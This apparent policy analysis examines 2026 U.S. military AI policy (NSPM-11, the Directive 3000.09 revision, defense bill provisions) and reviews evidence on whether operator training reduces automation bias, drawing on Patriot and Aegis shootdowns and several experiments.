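The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The update was to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The order to revise the Directive contains no instruction on training.

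A separate part of NSPM-11 gave the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until October 3, to develop and implement an "AI for National Security Curriculum". Relevant personnel must learn to use AI systems according to guidance and keep up with the capabilities and limitations of current AI.

This curriculum could reach people the Directive leaves out, including the analyst in the Chinese ship incident. But it covers AI in general, while measure G is about the particular systems a person uses. The memorandum also does not mention automation bias or require anyone to certify or test the people who take the course.

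The revised Directive was due on September 3, but no public text of it could be found as of early December 2026. In July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, described the update as still pending. Nearly three weeks after the deadline, Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, still cited the Directive's existing review as current policy. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without publishing it, but the latest version outsiders can read is from 2023, and they cannot tell whether its training requirements will remain.

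Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported Pentagon plans for a new command for drones and other unmanned systems, due to begin operating by October 2027. The memo set a December 4 deadline for directing the services on career fields for robotics. Dedicated careers could give operators time to build the expertise that Hawley's team wanted for Patriot crews, but creating a career field does not determine what its members will learn.

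### Speed and its critics

In NSPM-11, the administration argues that earlier governments imposed "undue bureaucracy" and slowed the adoption of AI while competitors pressed ahead. It says better AI protects American troops and allows more precise operations that harm fewer civilians. The memorandum also promises "rigorous oversight" and requires testing. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) nevertheless read it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption.

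There is also a technical argument for speed. Wood and Hamilton pointed out that models in the field benefit from retraining on current data from the war zone, but testing a new version can take longer than building the next one. Even small changes to a model's training can alter its behavior in ways that are hard to trace, so rather than cut the Pentagon's reviews, they proposed placing legal and operational advisers inside defense firms so that review runs alongside development. Operator training also falls behind if a model changes every few weeks and the training changes once a year.

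Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to the revision a week after Trump ordered it. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards and disrupted reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Countries that host American forces might then restrict American use of their bases or airspace, which would give adversaries a reason to cause such incidents by manipulating systems that the Pentagon had fielded in haste. Gallego also doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyze these risks.

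The letter contained six questions for Hegseth. One was how the new Directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents that result from the recommendations of decision-support systems. Covering those systems would extend the Directive well beyond weapons, to which it is now limited. None of the questions was about operator training, although Gallego expressed concern about any change that would curtail human judgment.

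In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that Directive 3000.09 maintains this. But the directive's 2023 text requires only appropriate levels of human judgment, and it allows for weapons that select and engage targets without further human input. A person in the loop also may not understand the system. The official added that responsibility for any AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, which is a strong reason to train both.

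Congress may write some of these rules into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the annual defense bill on June 10 (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill would make the Directive's senior review a legal requirement and specify what human judgment involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets.

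Two further provisions relate more directly to training. The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. In 2003, a shared record might have carried the warning from Jordan to Kuwait about false tracks, though it would help only if instructors used it. The Pentagon would also have to assess how AI affects the retention of essential skills, a concern Bainbridge raised about automation. Neither provision would set a standard that operators must meet.

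The House committee's version would instruct the Pentagon to update its policy with many of the same issues in mind, but it leaves more of the detail to the department. The watchdog group POGO (2026) has since described the defense bill as "almost done". It is not yet clear whether the bill still includes the Senate's provisions.

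## Does training stop operators from misjudging these systems?

Rules on training help only if trained operators judge these systems better than untrained ones. Experiments suggest that operators who have seen a particular system fail are less likely to follow its mistakes, though some still do. There is weaker evidence that general lessons about AI have the same effect.

The case for training is that designers keep operators in place to catch what the software handles badly, and operators can do this only if they know when to expect it. Drawing on earlier research, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) argued in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that trust should depend on the situation. Operators would learn how reliable the system is, what causes its errors and which conditions make those errors likely. They would then rely on it in most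 conditions and check it closely in the rest. A crew with this knowledge might also cope with a fault that the designers never foresaw, which a fixed safeguard probably would not catch.

### Drills and expertise

Hawley's team distinguished routine expertise, the ability to do the job well when everything works as it should, from adaptive expertise, the ability to recognize that something is out of the ordinary and work out what to do. Crew drills suit a task like setting up a battery, where the steps come in a fixed order, but they work much less well for an air battle, where the right next step depends on what is happening. A trainee could meet the standard for every task and still not know how to fight the battle. Hawley later wrote that such training makes operators brittle in the same sense as the software.

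Adding a few surprises to the drills does not solve this. If instructors keep replaying the false missile track of 2003, trainees learn to spot that one fault as part of the routine. The team estimated that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognize it and begin to game it. They wanted confusing, varied scenarios, followed by an expert's explanation of why each decision was right or wrong.

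This takes a long time. Research that the team cited put the minimum for an entry-level expert at 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work. The team's estimates for comparable jobs in 2006 were:

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Army Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US Army Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
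| US en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months |

More than half of the American enlisted course covered maintenance. The team did not claim that the Israelis' or the air traffic controllers' training was the right length, and it gave no error rates to show whether longer training reduced mistakes.

The Army changed its training after 2003. In his 2017 assessment, Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It added oversight of engagement decisions and put incidents like those of 2003 into the training. Instructors taught trainees how to query the system for evidence for or against its classification of a track. But courses were not much longer, and most of the changes were additions to an old curriculum. Operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley considered the problem only "partially corrected".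 In tests of new Patriot software, the same kinds of error still occurred, especially when events did not go as expected.

This is the judgment of one expert who had recommended longer training, and it is almost ten years old. Patriot's safety record would not settle the question either, because a drop in mistaken launches could be due to restrictions on firing and not the training. After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defense, and similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

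### Patriot and Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis, a similar air defense system used on ships, can also fire automatically unless an operator stops it, but the Navy has used it differently. Kahn and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology noted in a 2024 comparison that Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy preferred to have people decide. Several qualified sailors help identify a radar track, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode.

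A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment, which identifies friendly aircraft, might be faulty. It told crews to have as many air units as possible look at any contact that did not reply, but to assume the contact was an enemy if time was short. That assumption would not have protected the British Tornado shot down in 2003.

The Navy's approach did not prevent a much deadlier error. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported that it was military and descending. The crew was fighting Iranian ships at the time and had warnings of an attack that weekend.

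The comparison shows that two services can run similar technology in very different ways, and that over-trust and under-trust can both be deadly, but it does not show whose training was better. The two accidents happened 15 years apart in very different circumstances, and nobody has worked out how often each service's crews made mistakes in comparable conditions. The manual also came out three years after the Vincennes incident, so it is poor evidence of how that crew had trained. Hawley and colleagues reported that the Navy spent more than ten years after the shootdown reconsidering its training, and concluded that Aegis operators needed to practice making adaptive decisions as a team.

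### Practice with a system that fails

Experiments can isolate the effect of experience better than accidents can. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed faults and, if the student agreed, repaired them. The students first spent about four hours learning the system, including how to diagnose faults without the aid, and had to pass a test. The experimenters then warned them all that the aid was not perfect and that they should always cross-check its diagnosis.

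Half the students saw the aid make a wrong diagnosis at the start of the main session, and the other half saw only correct ones. At the end, the aid gave everyone a wrong diagnosis. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen it fail followed that diagnosis (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had (5%). The experimenters had assigned students to the groups at random, and both groups had received the same warning, so seeing the failure probably made the difference.

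The numbers are small. The first failure also came at most about two hours before the last, so the experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts. Reichenbach and colleagues cited an earlier study using the same kind of task, in which people who experienced failures during training were less complacent afterwards.

Telling people to check would not have prevented all the errors. Six of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had not checked every relevant reading. The other five had, but four of them seem not to have taken in what they saw.

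Training can also reduce one kind of error without reducing another. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), gave 24 people an aid that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced missed alarms, while others only heard that failures might occur. The first group later made fewer errors of omission but was no better at resisting wrong diagnoses. Trainers may therefore have to demonstrate each kind of failure separately, which they can do only for failures they know about.

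The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* was more pessimistic, concluding that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. The first conclusion fits the Berlin experiments if "prevented" means eliminated, since two students who had seen the aid fail still followed it. But a reduction from 20% to 5% would be valuable to an air defense unit if it carried over to real crews.

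### General knowledge of AI

Many people who use military AI will get a general course, such as the curriculum the White House ordered in June 2026, and no practice on the particular system they will use. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, give some reason to worry about short general courses. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in pictures as friendly or enemy. Respondents then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. They also scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it.

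Among people who received AI advice, those with the least AI background had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer. The estimate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggested that people who know a little about AI become overconfident about it, while people who know a lot also see its limits. If so, a short course could make beginners more likely to defer to a machine.

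However, the study compared people who already differed in background rather than testing a training course. Its measure also counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The estimate for the most knowledgeable respondents is uncertain, since only 25 answered both AI knowledge questions correctly.

People who were better at the task also relied less on the AI. Those who got every practice picture right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. The skilled group also changed their answers more often when told that the AI had been tested extensively (about 20%) than when told that testing was still under way (16%). For the least skilled, the description made little difference. This supports teaching operators to do the job by hand before they supervise a machine that does it.

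In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took the same test. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier trials with an AI adviser, against 9.0% for the public. The researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8% of the time and the public 18%, after adjusting for several differences between the groups. The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

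West Point teaches all its cadets to work with AI tools, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". The researchers thought this training might explain the result but could not prove it. The cadets were a selected group, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools were more familiar. Once the researchers accounted for whether someone was a cadet, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. Something else about the cadets, such as their military training or how the academy selects them, may therefore matter more than what they know about AI. The test also involved students looking at pictures rather than serving operators working at a console.

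The same paper reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. It concludes that whatever protects cadets from over-trust does not reduce under-trust. These figures are doubtful because the paper seems to have included trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, though it says it counted only those in which the AI contradicted it. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about 44% of them. That makes roughly 519 trials with advice, and the paper counted 516. If so, a cadet who was already right and kept the same answer was counted as having rejected correct advice.

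### Objections to relying on training

Some decisions come too fast for a trained operator's doubts to matter. Hawley accepts this for ballistic missiles, and thinks operators who supervise too closely during a mass attack could be overwhelmed. But crews and commanders make many important decisions well before an engagement, such as which mode to use and how to find out where friendly aircraft will be, and training can improve those decisions. It can do little for a crew that has only seconds to overrule a false track, so that case requires better software or tighter limits on automatic fire.

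**Under-trust.** Operators who learn that a system fails may start to ignore it when it is right. In the Berlin experiment, students who saw the aid fail early trusted it less for the rest of the session, but they responded by checking more. They looked at 97% of the readings needed to verify a correct diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others, and did not take significantly longer. This is encouraging, but the students could always find the right answer by checking, which a missile crew often can't do. Hawley and colleagues doubted whether even well-prepared operators could learn exactly when to trust a system.

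What operators learn about one AI model may be wrong for its replacement. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. Its October figures in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. An analyst used to a model that usually declines to guess could easily mistake another model's guess for a reliable answer.

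Good habits, such as checking a claim against its source, probably carry over to any model, but operators also need to know where to look for errors. In the experiment with missed alarms, caution did not carry over even between two functions of the same aid. Kahn and colleagues recommended in 2024 that organizations and governments consider requiring users to requalify where the technology warrants it. For models that change every few weeks, a short briefing on each update, with examples of the new errors, may be more realistic than a full course.

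An organization that has trained its operators can more easily blame them for a bad design. Hawley thought the crews in both 2003 shootdowns had done what the Army had trained them to do, yet an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Like Ding, Hawley criticized a buying process that uncovers design faults too late to fix, so operators have to work around them.

Defenders of training argue that it was never meant to work alone. The Political Declaration also calls for testing, well-defined uses and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Their argument is good where those other measures exist. But a course is cheaper and quicker than a redesign, so a service under pressure to field a system has a reason to do only the training.

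### Interfaces, verification and staffing

A clearer interface helps every operator, including those with little training. Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, and Hawley wanted more points at which operators could influence an engagement. But people can ignore a display. US regulators found that the design of Tesla's Autopilot did not keep drivers sufficiently engaged, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent alerts and other controls. Regulators opened a new investigation four months later. Kahn and colleagues noted that the recall's software update came without training and that its instructions were easy to ignore. More information on the display would also not have helped the Berlin students who looked at every reading and still followed the aid.

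For AI-derived intelligence, independent verification looks more promising than training alone. In the Chinese ship incident, the commanders reportedly did not know that a chatbot had produced the central claim, so a course on chatbots might not have made them suspicious. A rule that someone else must check the central claim before any use of force would have applied whether or not they knew its source. The checker would need to use the original intelligence, because a second report based on the same chatbot answer would repeat the error. Planners usually have time for this check before boarding a ship, but air defense crews often do not have time before they must act.

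Staffing determines whether expertise lasts. In 2006, Hawley and colleagues reported that Israeli Patriot crews on alert had three officers in the control cabin, and that operators who failed a periodic exam automatically came off alert duty. Among American models, they preferred the Army's warrant officer pilots, who remain expert aviators throughout their careers while other officers move on to staff jobs and command. Skitka's results with two-person crews suggest that adding people without such expertise would probably achieve less.
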